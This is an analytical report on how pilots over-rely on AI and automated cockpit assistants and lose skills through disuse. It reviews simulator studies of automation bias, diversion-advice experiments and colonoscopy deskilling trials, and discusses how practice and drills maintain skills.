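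Automation bias is the tendency to let a system's output replace one's own search for information. *Automation Bias*, a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes such output as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking". Automation bias concerns how someone reaches a particular judgement, whereas complacency concerns attention over time. A pilot who hasn't looked at the fuel for an hour is complacent, while one who is alert and working hard on an engine problem shows automation bias if they accept the assistant's diagnosis instead of reading the engine instruments.

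Skill fade is the loss of a mastered skill through lack of practice. The researcher Stephen Casner described it to Inside Science as "use it or lose it". It shows up in unaided performance, which is how well a crew does a task without the assistant. The other terms describe what pilots do while the assistant is running.

### Three hard cases

Suppose again that an airliner has lost the fluid in one hydraulic system, and that an AI assistant recommends an airport for the diversion.

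In one version, the captain accepts the airport the assistant suggests without looking at its weather or runway, and the advice is correct. The crew had no information that favored another airport, so this isn't over-reliance. The captain may still have a habit of not checking, which would cause trouble on another day, but no one could tell that from a good landing. Skipping the check isn't always a fault, either. If smoke were filling the cabin, it might be wiser to take the nearest adequate airport at once than to compare six.

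In another version, the assistant leaves the weakened brakes out of its calculation and recommends a runway that is too short. The first officer calculates landing distances well in every simulator check, and the figures needed are on the display. But the recommendation looks sensible, so the first officer never begins the calculation. This is over-reliance without a loss of skill, so extra practice at calculating landing distances would do little to help.

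Another pilot might see the mistake about the brakes immediately and reject the advice, but then choose an airport badly or too late after years of letting software compare them. This pilot's problem is skill fade rather than complacency or over-reliance.

These problems can also make each other worse. A pilot who can't do the comparison may go back to advice already known to be flawed, because they have nothing better. A pilot who has lost the feel for how much fuel a diversion takes is also less likely to notice a wrong figure. But training that treats these problems as one will probably give some pilots the wrong practice.

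### Absent or wrong

When an assistant is absent, the pilots know they are on their own, and the situation tests their skill. If the assistant is present but wrong, they must first notice the error. An assistant that runs normally but overlooks a problem creates the same difficulty, since pilots may take the lack of a warning to mean that all is well.

Suppose a crew can do a task unaided 95 per cent of the time, and so copes that often when the assistant is absent (the numbers here are invented). When the assistant is wrong, the crew must first notice the error. If it notices half the time, it copes in 0.5 × 0.95, or about 48 per cent, of cases. Perfecting the unaided skill would raise this only to 50 per cent, while noticing 80 per cent of the errors would raise it to 76 per cent.

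A crew can often survive bad advice that it never notices, so the calculation overstates that danger. But it underestimates the harm when a crew discovers the error ten minutes later, because the crew then has less fuel and time left and has to abandon an explanation it had already accepted.

### Errors of omission and commission

Researchers divide errors caused by automation bias into two kinds. In an error of omission, people miss a problem because the system did not flag it. In an error of commission, they follow a wrong instruction or recommendation without checking it against other information, or despite contradictory information.

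*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that counted both. Eighty students used a desktop flight simulation, in which they kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button at each point along a route, and responded when gauges went into a red zone. Half had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this half that the aid could be wrong and said that the gauges and map were always right. The eight short flights included 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them, and on six other occasions it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted.

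The omission rate is the share of unannounced events that a person missed. Skitka counted any response as noticing, even pressing the wrong button. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events, or 41 per cent, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3 per cent. Having the aid therefore raised the omission rate by about 38 percentage points.

The commission rate is the number of wrong instructions followed, divided by the number given. Students followed an average of 3.92 out of six, or 65 per cent, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Students without the aid had no instructions to follow, so there was no comparison figure.

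Exaggerated faith in the aid doesn't explain these errors, because the students underestimated it. They thought it announced about 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent. Those who felt it let them hand over responsibility made more errors of both kinds. The aid still improved performance overall, as students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. The harm occurred in the few events where the aid failed, but in an airliner those events could matter more than all the others.

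### Counting reliance on advice

With an assistant that gives advice, the simplest measure is how often pilots accept it, but that can mislead. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three ways to call acceptance excessive:

1. People accept advice more often than the system is right.
2. They accept a larger share of the wrong advice than of the right advice.
3. They accept wrong advice where they would have been right alone, more often than they accept right advice where they would have been wrong alone.

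Suppose an assistant makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right, and a pilot accepts 80 of the right ones and all 10 wrong ones. The first test shows no problem, because the share of advice the pilot accepted equals the share that was right, 90 per cent. The second test shows a problem, because the pilot accepted all the wrong advice but only 89 per cent of the right advice. The third test comes closest to measuring the harm an assistant does, but it requires knowing what the pilot would have decided unaided.

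A pilot who rejected all of an assistant's output would catch every error but gain nothing from the assistant. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore argues that a test of how well people catch AI errors must also measure whether they leave correct output alone.

People also make mistakes without AI, so measuring how many errors come from depending on it requires a comparison group that works unaided. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, people who saw wrong AI suggestions chose wrongly more often than people who saw no suggestions. Experience helped only somewhat. When the AI gave only an answer, and that answer was wrong, tutors chose wrongly 66 per cent of the time and other online participants 76 per cent. Tutoring is very different from flying, but the result is a reason not to assume that experts are immune.

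### A false fire message

Mosier and colleagues tested professional pilots in a simulator with the computer displays of a modern airliner. In one event, the system gave a false engine fire message. The pilots had five other indications they could check for a fire, but virtually all of them shut the engine down, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000).

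That is an extreme rate of commission errors, but the event was unusual. Some of the pilots may have been carrying out their engine-fire drill more than deferring to a computer. Pilots have no such drill for advice about a diversion, so this result doesn't predict how often they would follow it.

The researchers also told some of the pilots that they would have to account for their performance. This made no significant difference, although pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Some pilots later "remembered" cues that they had expected but never saw. Even a crew's honest account of how carefully it checked an assistant may therefore be unreliable.

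A second pilot may not catch what the first misses. Skitka tested 144 students, 48 of them alone and the rest in pairs. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions, and having a partner made no significant difference to either number. An on-screen prompt to verify each instruction also made no significant difference, but a briefing about the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions participants followed.

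The partners in this experiment were poor stand-ins for a pilot monitoring, because they had up to 75 multiplication problems to work through and no airline training in challenging a colleague. A parallel NASA simulation also found automation bias in two-person crews of professional pilots, but it had no pilots flying alone for comparison, so the evidence doesn't show that a trained second pilot is useless. Still, two people can both miss something the system doesn't alert them to, which is a problem for any argument that simply counts the second pilot as an extra check.

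### A flawed route between thunderstorms

Alarms and gauges are simple compared with the judgement that an AI assistant is meant to support. An older experiment comes closer. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots a computer tool for rerouting round bad weather. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The researchers divided them into three groups of ten:

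- One group drew routes on a map, and the computer calculated the time, the fuel and the best altitudes.
- Another could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain.
- The last had both of these tools, and the computer also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem.

One problem was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio with scattered thunderstorms along the way. For the last group, the computer first suggested an eastern route between two severe storms. This was a poor route because summer storms in Texas can grow and merge, but the software treated the weather forecast as certain. The pilots knew that forecasts can be wrong, so they had the knowledge to reject the route.

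| Choice | Drew routes only | Could ask for a route | Also received one unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the poor eastern route to San Antonio | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Took the more efficient northern route on an Oakland to Joliet flight | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The numbers for the poor route are small. If the tools made no difference, a gap at least as large as one pilot in ten versus four in ten would still arise by chance about 15 per cent of the time. The results on the flight to Joliet favour the computer. Four pilots who drew their own routes went south into a headwind, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3 per cent more fuel, and three of the pilots in that group had never looked at the winds.

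The pilots' reasoning is more revealing than the number who made the poor decision. Nine of the ten who received an unrequested suggestion for San Antonio worked out alternatives in detail, more than in either of the other groups. Several drew a western route, rejected it because the forecast included moderate turbulence late in the flight, and then returned to the computer's route without examining it as critically. One said afterwards he would have preferred the western route.

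These pilots had not accepted the advice blindly, so Layton and colleagues thought "overreliance" was a shallow label and preferred to explain the behavior by what each tool led pilots to look at. On another flight, pilots who had to draw a route leg by leg zoomed in on the point where it passed close to a storm, and began to consider that the storm might move. Most of the pilots who were given a complete suggested route looked at it on the national map, where it seemed fine.

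This complicates premise 3, the assumption that crews notice in time when the assistant is missing or wrong. A pilot can check a good deal and still judge the alternatives more strictly than the computer's suggestion, so an instructor who sees a pilot open several weather pages and compare two routes could be wrong to conclude that the pilot is checking properly. The pilot who drew his own route and still flew between the storms shows why the unaided group matters, because the computer can't have caused his choice.

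### Choosing a diversion with an adviser

Thirty years later, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, ran a similar comparison for diversions. They recruited 32 professional pilots from four German airlines, nearly all of them first officers, with a median of 2,500 flying hours. Each pilot flew alone in a desktop Airbus A320 simulator, with a tablet that listed nearby airports and the runways, weather, distance and remaining fuel for each. The researchers made four versions of the tablet software and gave each version to eight pilots.

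The basic version only displayed the list. A second version ranked the airports once an emergency began and recommended up to three. A third highlighted possible problems, such as a wet runway, during normal flight and adjusted the highlights in an emergency, but it never recommended an airport. The fourth combined the highlights in normal flight with recommendations in an emergency.

The software was a formula with weights that the researchers had tuned by hand, not a learned model. It was probably just as hard for the pilots to understand, because it weighed many criteria at once. But it couldn't give fluent explanations or answer questions, so the experiment doesn't test how persuasive a language model would be.

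The crucial problem involved a flight from Sharm El Sheikh to Hamburg. About an hour before landing, a power cut closed Hamburg's airport. The software recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but it did not account for traffic, and many other aircraft would also be heading there. The researchers had told the pilots that the software considered only what the table displayed. They counted pilots as over-reliant if they chose Hanover without thinking about traffic, but not if they considered traffic and expected to find room.

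| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Chance of at least this many if the version made no difference from the basic one |
|---|---|---|
| Basic list | 1 of 8 | – |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2% |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 14% |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 28% |

This is the most direct evidence on premise 3 for the kind of advice an AI assistant would give, and it is discouraging. The pilots had enough time and knew the system's limits. A focus group of other pilots had brought up the traffic at Hanover without prompting, and any airline pilot could have worked out the missing fact without calculation or rare skill. Of the three pilots in the recommendations group who set the suggestions aside and thought for themselves, two considered traffic.

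Each group had only eight pilots, so the true change in risk, estimated as a sixfold increase, could be anything from almost none to a factor of 39. Pilots who asked for the airline's preferences learned that Hanover was one of them, so choosing it was less foolish than it looks from the count alone. Each pilot also had no colleague who might have mentioned the traffic.

The case for continuous support is weaker than the case against recommendations. Zhang and Reicherts (2025), in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, say continuous support led to less over-reliance. But the difference was between six pilots in eight and four in eight, and a difference at least that large would arise about 30 per cent of the time if the two versions were equally risky. The highlights could mislead too. The software marked slightly wet runways in red, including Berlin's, and some pilots turned towards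 Hanover partly because of this, even though they thought the wet runway was harmless.

Agreement with an assistant proves little about whether pilots are deferring to it. In another problem from the same experiment, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea. The software recommended Casablanca, and 31 of the 32 pilots who received recommendations chose it. Nearly all the pilots with the basic list chose it too. Without this comparison, the first group's choice might have looked like obedience.

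The assistant did save time in urgent events. After an engine failure, pilots with any of the three more helpful versions decided about 85 to 119 seconds sooner than those with the basic list, although the smallest of these gains was only marginally significant. For the heart attack, pilots with both kinds of help were about 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, which was also only marginally significant. Zhang and colleagues think these pilots had already prepared a plan in normal flight and only needed the recommendation to confirm it, while the others had to work backwards from the recommendation to see whether it made sense.

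One pilot compared this to a rule of good teamwork. A captain should ask for the first officer's view before naming an airport, because naming one first makes it harder for the first officer to offer an independent view. An assistant that opens with a recommendation tells both pilots its choice before asking for theirs. An airline could ask crews to name their own preference first, though this would take time and the experiment didn't test it.

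### Longer use and harder decisions

Each pilot's session in the diversion experiment lasted about 90 minutes, but an airline crew might use an assistant for years. In another of their studies, Zhang and Reicherts found that over-reliance rose as people kept using a system that gave recommendations, even when the sessions were short and spread out. In two further studies, they found that people relied on recommendations fairly sensibly for easy decisions but became much more over-reliant for difficult ones. A person who has little idea of the answer can't easily judge the advice.

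If this holds for pilots, they would be worst at detecting the assistant's errors in unforeseen events, where they have no rehearsed response to compare with its suggestion. Pilots whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed said they wouldn't trust an AI blindly, but they also rejected reviewing every recommendation. Both attitudes are reasonable, and they leave open which recommendations pilots would check.

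Language models might instead comment on the pilot's own plan. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches with 21 people choosing investments. One assistant recommended funds, and the other asked people to write down their plan and reasons, then gave feedback. The feedback led to slightly better results, while the recommendations took less mental effort and offered more new ideas. People's preferences were evenly split. A crew dealing with a failure can't stop to write out its plan, but it could say the plan aloud, as FORDEC already encourages. The study's participants didn't face the time pressure or consequences of flight.

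### The JARVIS trial and other flight tests

In the trial of AIR-DA, the JARVIS project's airborne AI assistant, the 21 commercial pilots flew each of three situations once with the assistant and once without it, between 29 September and 30 October 2025. According to CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, the researchers tracked the pilots' eyes to see how they divided their attention, and recorded their strategic decisions about the rest of the flight. They also studied workload and situational awareness, and asked the pilots how far they trusted the system. The team was still evaluating the data when CORDIS described the trial. DLR says the results should show how much support such an assistant can give in the cockpit.

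Having pilots fly each situation with and without AIR-DA is a good way to measure how much it helps, because it compares pilots with themselves, but it is less useful for measuring dependence. The pilots were new to AIR-DA, so their flights without it show how people perform before they have grown used to an assistant. CORDIS mentions no flights in which AIR-DA was set up to give wrong advice, and a trial can't measure the rate of commission errors without them. The eye-tracking may still prove useful, because if pilots looked less at their instruments when AIR-DA was running, that would be an early sign of the conditions in which errors of omission occur.

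The trial of the Stanford copilot has a similar design. FlightGlobal reports that 24 US Air Force test-pilot students flew the Learjet with and without the assistant so that researchers could measure its effect on workload, decisions and the diagnosis of ambiguous failures. The researchers tried rarer events, including chains of failures, only in the simulator. The results were still under analysis when Aeronautics Magazine's *Air Force Tests AI Copilot to Reduce Pilot Workload* described the project. One of the developers told the magazine that the assistant is essentially an advanced search tool, which finds the right procedure faster than a pilot can. A pilot can check a procedure fairly easily by reading which fault it is for. In an unforeseen event, there may be no right procedure, and the search could still return one that seems plausible.

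DARWIN is a European project on digital assistants for the cockpit. DLR's *DARWIN* states that in flight trials the project's digital co-pilot reduced workload and improved pilots' awareness of the situation, and that the trials support flying with one pilot. But lower workload is ambiguous evidence for premise 3. Pilots may have more attention to spare for checking the assistant, or they may feel less busy because they have stopped checking it.

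Premise 3 is therefore the weakest of the five so far. In Skitka's experiment and in the diversion study, people often failed to notice when a system was wrong or silent, although they had the information and ability to do so. The situation that matters most is one in which two trained airline pilots have used a reliable AI assistant for months and then get a fluent but mistaken diagnosis of a failure that fits no checklist. There is still little evidence about that situation, and none of these experiments tested it.

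## Which flying skills fade when a machine does the work

When pilots stop practising, their hand-eye skills last fairly well. These are scanning the instruments and moving the controls to hold a heading, height or speed. Cognitive skills seem to fade much sooner. They include keeping track of the aircraft's position, planning the next step, and recognising and diagnosing failures. An AI assistant would partly take over these cognitive skills, so premise 1, that practice maintains such skills, depends mainly on them.

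### Four months without practice

In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer published the classic experiment on how flying skills fade. They taught two groups to fly on instruments, gave one twice as many training runs as the other, and retested both after 120 days without practice. According to *The Doing*, a review of research on skill retention (Gawron, 2019), the groups lost more of their ability to carry out procedures than to steer. Emergency procedures declined more than those that were part of continuous flying. The group with more training did better throughout.

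Sitterley and Berge found a similar pattern in simulated spaceflight in 1972. People's control of the vehicle declined only moderately for about the first three months. Their grasp of procedures was much worse after one month and dropped sharply again at four.

But Prophet, who surveyed the literature on flying skills in 1976, saw no fundamental difference between steering and procedures after allowing for how well organised the task is. In steering, each movement changes the instrument readings, which prompt the next movement, whereas the steps of a procedure may have no connection to one another. If Prophet was right, pilots who understand why each step follows from the last may retain a procedure about as well as they retain their steering skills.

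### Sixteen pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator

Airline pilots fly constantly, with no four-month break, but machines do much of the work. Their airlines expect them to follow what the machines are doing, and that might be enough to maintain their skills. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested this in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* with 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. A second pilot working for the researchers carried out the tasks that each pilot delegated but never gave advice or pointed out a problem.

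To test hand-eye skills, the researchers had the pilots follow a programmed route with three levels of automation. At the highest level, the autopilot flew. At the middle level, the pilots flew by hand and followed the flight director. At the lowest level, they flew raw data, with both systems off. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised raw data flying to maintain their skills.

The pilots still flew fairly well by hand. During the arrival and the final approach, the level of automation made no statistically significant difference to how well they held the assigned course, speed and altitude. The exception was the missed approach, when a crew abandons the landing and climbs away. Pilots flying raw data strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases, compared with 2 of 32 when they had the flight director. (One sentence in the paper reverses these two conditions,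 but its table of results gives them in this order.) Casner and colleagues describe the hand-eye skills as mostly intact but rusty, which seems fair, though 12 of 32 is a high rate for such a busy moment.

The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer. They used radio beacons instead, as all of them had learned to do in their early training and none had practised recently. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, and fifteen reached it. The trouble came afterwards:

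- Four pilots failed to begin a descent to an altitude that they had just read off the chart and said aloud.
- Four never set the course for the final approach.
- Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, by two nautical miles or more.
- Three descended below the minimum altitude for the approach.
- Six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing.

Only one pilot completed the whole task without any of these errors. The pilots could still work the radio equipment, but they had more trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was and what had to happen next, which the computer normally does for them.

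### Three failures without an alert

Casner and colleagues also gave each pilot three instrument failures, having secretly disabled the usual warnings. In one, the pilot's altimeter lagged behind the true altitude, and in another, the heading indicator was wrong. In both cases, other instruments still gave the correct reading. In the last failure, a blockage made every airspeed reading false, much as ice did on Air France flight 447.

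| Number of pilots, out of 16, who | Altimeter | Heading indicator | Airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Visibly checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the problem | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Strayed from the altitude or heading, or set off the stall warning | 12 | 6 | 15 |

Nearly all the pilots noticed something odd, but many didn't diagnose the problem in time. With the faulty altimeter, 75 per cent of them strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, including all five who never checked the other altimeters but also seven of the 11 who did. The pilots who strayed disregarded correct guidance from the flight director. They relied on the automation too little, and better knowledge of when to trust it would have helped them.

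When the airspeed reading was false, all but one of the pilots slowed the aircraft until the stall warning went off. Fourteen then correctly lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots had the problem under control after at most two warnings, while the rest set off between 4 and 13 each. Fifteen pilots eventually diagnosed the failure, so many of them must have done so late or struggled to act on the diagnosis.

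These results cast some doubt on premise 1 because practice did not seem to help. Seven pilots said their airline's recurrent training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, and they did no better than the other nine on any of the three failures. Casner and colleagues suspect that the practice covered only a few familiar failures, a possibility they had raised in a 2013 study of airline training. Groups of seven and nine are too small to reveal a moderate benefit, but a large one would probably have shown up.

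### Wandering thoughts

A researcher asked the pilots about every two minutes, except during the failures, whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally or something else. They were thinking about something else 20 per cent of the time when the autopilot was flying, and 7 per cent of the time when they were flying raw data.

Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and set off more stall warnings during the airspeed failure (0.76). Casner and colleagues think that pilots keep these skills if they follow what the automation is doing, because this gives them mental practice, and that pilots who habitually let their minds drift lose the skills because they miss that practice.

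That is plausible, but the data would look the same if less able pilots were more prone to both drifting and errors. Drifting during the test could also have caused some of the navigation errors without any long-term loss of skill. With 16 pilots, the true correlation for navigation errors could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

A more basic limit is that Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they didn't observe anyone's skills fading. They inferred it from good early training, little recent practice and poor performance. Some of these pilots may never have been very good at diagnosing silent instrument failures. On a real flight, the other pilot would also have spoken up. The researchers chose an airport that most of the pilots had never flown to, which made the navigation harder. Even so, these were experienced professionals, and the contrast between their steady flying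 and their poor navigation is hard to explain without some loss of practice.

### Hand-flying needs recent practice too

Other research is less reassuring about hand-eye skills. In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fare airline immediately after their annual licence check. Each flew an instrument approach and a missed approach by hand, with one engine failed and no autopilot, flight director or automatic thrust. An examiner rated 78 per cent of the pilots as good and the rest as tolerable but noticeably weak, although none had failed the licence check.

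Total flying hours did not predict performance on any measure, but pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the previous month held their speed more steadily. The average was three approaches. The correlation was about 0.44, so recent practice could account for roughly a fifth of the differences between pilots in speed control. Pilots with long experience of older, less automated aircraft used the controls more smoothly in places, but did not fly a more accurate path.

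Ebbatson compared practice with dozens of measures, so a few of the weaker links are probably due to chance. The link with airspeed is strong enough to take seriously, but skill could lead to practice rather than result from it. Pilots have some choice about when to disconnect the autopilot, and those who fly well by hand may do it more often.

*Flying the Needles*, a study of airline pilots on instrument approaches, avoids some of this problem by comparing fleets. It reports that long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, followed the approach path less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice again predicted performance better than total experience did.

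Hand-eye skills do fade, but pilots mostly lose precision. Speed control seems to decline first, and in Casner's experiment it declined most during the missed approach, when the pilots were busiest. A pilot who is 15 knots fast will usually see this on the speed display and correct it, but the display doesn't show when a pilot has lost track of the next step in the approach.

Accident records can't show which kind of skill loss is more dangerous. In *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, Leonidov (2025) collected 73 cases from 2010 to 2024 in which airliner crews lost control in flight. Investigators cited poor hand-flying, late recognition of what the aircraft was doing or wrong control inputs in 41 of them. That count doesn't separate handling errors from failures of understanding, and flight 447 involved both.

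### Using a planning tool is not practice

An assistant that compares diversion airports does calculations that pilots would otherwise do themselves. An experiment with American university students, published in 2020, suggests that pilots don't keep the skill just by seeing the assistant's answers.

The students learned to plan flights with a circular slide rule, working out headings, ground speeds, distances and fuel. They trained until they could pass a practice test without a mistake. The 46 who finished the experiment then did five sets of problems at two-week intervals. Everyone used the slide rule for the first and last sets. For the three sets in between, one group kept using it, another used a tablet version that did the calculations, and the third group alternated between the two.

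| Used in the three middle sessions | Correct in first session | Correct in last session |
|---|---|---|
| Slide rule | 70% | 50% |
| Alternating | 83% | 47% |
| Tablet | 77% | 37% |

The tablet group lost 40 percentage points, twice as many as the slide-rule group, and the difference was statistically significant. The tablet group also found the last session harder work than the first. The alternating group fell in between but did not differ reliably from either of the other groups.

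These students were beginners, and nobody told them which answers they had got wrong. Even the slide-rule group's performance dropped sharply after the first session and then stayed level, so the students' original training was probably too short. The experiment also had no group that did nothing for eight weeks, so it can't show that using the tablet was worse than taking a break, only that it was a poor substitute for doing the calculations.

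The researchers had also interviewed six pilots, who were content to leave exact calculations to a computer. The pilots thought it was more important to be able to estimate the answer, because that is how they notice a wrong one. But they had learned to estimate by doing the calculations. If the pilots are right, crews need to keep working out diversion fuel themselves, partly so they can spot a wrong figure from the assistant.

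### What an AI assistant would take away

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has built a prototype that helps pilots choose an alternate airport, which requires the kind of skill that seems to fade fastest. In *Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype*, Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz write that automatically supplied facts can relieve pilots of "bothersome tasks like gathering data and combining information". These tasks may well be bothersome, but doing them gives pilots practice at the work they would face if the prototype failed.

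How much practice pilots lose to an assistant depends on how much they were getting before. Serious failures are rare, so most crews practise diagnosis mainly in the simulator. An assistant that activates only when something breaks would therefore take away little practice on ordinary flights. Pilots would lose more if the airline also left the assistant on throughout simulator training, but the airline can easily avoid that.

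Planning is different because pilots do it on every flight. They check their fuel against the forecast, consider where they would go if the destination closed, and revise the plan as conditions change. An assistant that does this continuously would take away hundreds of small chances to practice each year, and a few simulator sessions could hardly replace them. Planning is therefore the skill more likely to fade, although no study has yet followed airline crews who use such an assistant.

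*Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports an EASA survey in which 231 aviation professionals responded to eight imagined uses of AI. In one, an air traffic controller in 2035 supervises an automated system, has to intervene only about once a year and trains in a simulator every three months. A cyberattack then disables the system on a busy day. Of those who answered, 53 per cent were uncomfortable with their skills for handling this manually, and 32 per cent were comfortable. The case received the lowest overall rating of the eight, 3.6 out of 7.

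The survey closed in January 2024, and most respondents didn't have the job they were asked to imagine. Still, many weren't reassured by the fairly frequent simulator training included in the scenario. Respondents who explained why they rejected the scenario most often asked for regular manual practice.

### Doctors who worked with AI

More direct evidence about AI comes from medicine, although the task is very different. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined how well doctors who regularly used such software performed without it.

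The 19 doctors, at four Polish centres, were all experienced. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of examinations in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI in the three months afterwards. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports these figures and notes that the patients or the season could also explain the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, likewise warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible, in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

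A newer Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before AI and 27.2 per cent after it. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI, but once the researchers allowed for differences between patients, these doctors did about as well after losing it as they had before getting it.

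The two results conflict less than they seem to. The margin of error in the Norwegian trial allows for a fall to about 23 per cent among experienced doctors, nearly as large a fall as the Polish one. These doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose any skill. A few months with AI may weaken an expert's unaided performance, but the two studies don't establish that it does.

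Both studies are weak evidence about pilots. These doctors search a screen for growths many times a month, whereas a pilot may go years without diagnosing a serious failure on a real flight. Pilots could lose more skill than the doctors because they have fewer chances to practise, or less because their airlines regularly send them to a simulator.

### How often pilots need to practise

None of these researchers measured how long an airline pilot can go without planning a diversion or diagnosing a failure before performance suffers. The older experiments suggest that skill at procedures declines after weeks or a few months without practice, and skill at steering somewhat later. Ebbatson's results suggest that the amount of hand-flying a pilot has done in the past month affects performance, at least in speed control.

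Leonidov tries to be more exact by assuming that skill declines exponentially:

R(t) = R(0) × e^(−λt)

Here R(0) is the pilot's skill after practice, R(t) is the skill left after t months without practice, and λ is the rate of forgetting. Leonidov sets the lowest acceptable level at 80 per cent of the starting skill and uses a figure from Casner and colleagues, a 30 per cent loss of cognitive skill over four months. This gives a λ of about 0.09 a month, so the pilot would reach the 80 per cent limit after two and a half months.

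But Casner and colleagues report no such loss, and they couldn't have measured one because they tested each pilot only once. The number may be a mix-up, because they do report that wandering thoughts accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in navigation errors, and they describe the four-month gap in the 1971 experiment. The number greatly affects how often pilots would need to practise. If they lost 15 per cent in four months instead of 30, the same formula would allow five and a half months between sessions.

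In the studies that Gawron reviews, people who had learned a skill more thoroughly generally still performed better after a long gap, but they still needed practice. Prophet concluded that the amount people forget depends mostly on the length of the gap, so well-trained people do better largely because they start from a higher level. This is a reason to have new pilots master diagnosis and planning before they begin to use an AI assistant. Pilots who have had an assistant since their first day at the airline may have much less skill to lose or to fall back on.

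Occasional practice may also be a weak substitute for flying regularly as part of a job. In 1967, Caines and Dainoff compared American military pilots and found that those who flew only to stay proficient had more deficiencies than those whose jobs involved flying. The gap was widest in tasks that required pilots to take in information quickly while moving the controls.

Pilots may not need an expensive simulator to practice thinking skills. Casner and colleagues suggest that desktop simulators could maintain skills such as navigation and diagnosis. In a 1974 experiment by Sitterley, people who rehearsed a simulated spacecraft landing without a moving display showed no significant loss of skill after four months. A pilot could also plan a diversion on paper during a quiet hour in cruise, then compare it with the assistant's plan.

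People also relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. According to a 1972 review that Gawron cites, they typically need less than half as many practice runs to regain their old level. Commercial pilots whose instrument flying had lapsed needed about 25 minutes of instruction on the ground and an hour and a half in the air. An airline can provide that cheaply in advance, but a crew whose assistant fails in an emergency may have only minutes.

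## Fixed drills compared with varied and unannounced practice

Airlines drill their pilots in predictable emergencies because a crew with only minutes to spare needs the right response ready. Premise 2 also requires that skills practised on known emergencies carry over to events nobody has rehearsed. Whether they carry over seems to depend on the form of the practice as well as the amount.

### What a drill does well

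A drill lets a pilot act correctly with very little thought, which is useful because stress interferes with thought. According to Dismukes, Goldsmith and Kochan (2015), in *Effects of Acute Stress on Aircrew Performance*, a difficult situation at first focuses people's attention and may even improve their performance. But if it becomes threatening and they doubt that they can manage it, they grow anxious, and anxiety degrades attention and working memory. A well-practised response makes few demands on either. It may also prevent some of the anxiety, because a pilot who knows what to do has less reason to doubt the outcome.

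Some emergencies leave time only for a drilled response. On 26 August 2011, an ambulance helicopter ran out of fuel near Mosby, Missouri, and its engine stopped. In simulator recreations starting at about 300 feet, test pilots simultaneously moved the stick back, the collective lever down and the left pedal forward. The ambulance pilot did not make the right inputs, and all four people on board died. According to Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World, Part 2*, this failure at first perplexed investigators, because he was a highly trained former Apache pilot. Airliner crews usually have more time, but if their aircraft stalls near the ground, they can't work out the recovery from first principles either.

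In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) recommend that pilots overlearn recovery responses, which means practising them well after they first succeed. They also recommend that pilots know the cues that call for each response. Ordinary drills often leave out these cues. When an instructor announces that the next exercise is an engine failure, the pilot practises the response but not recognising the failure.

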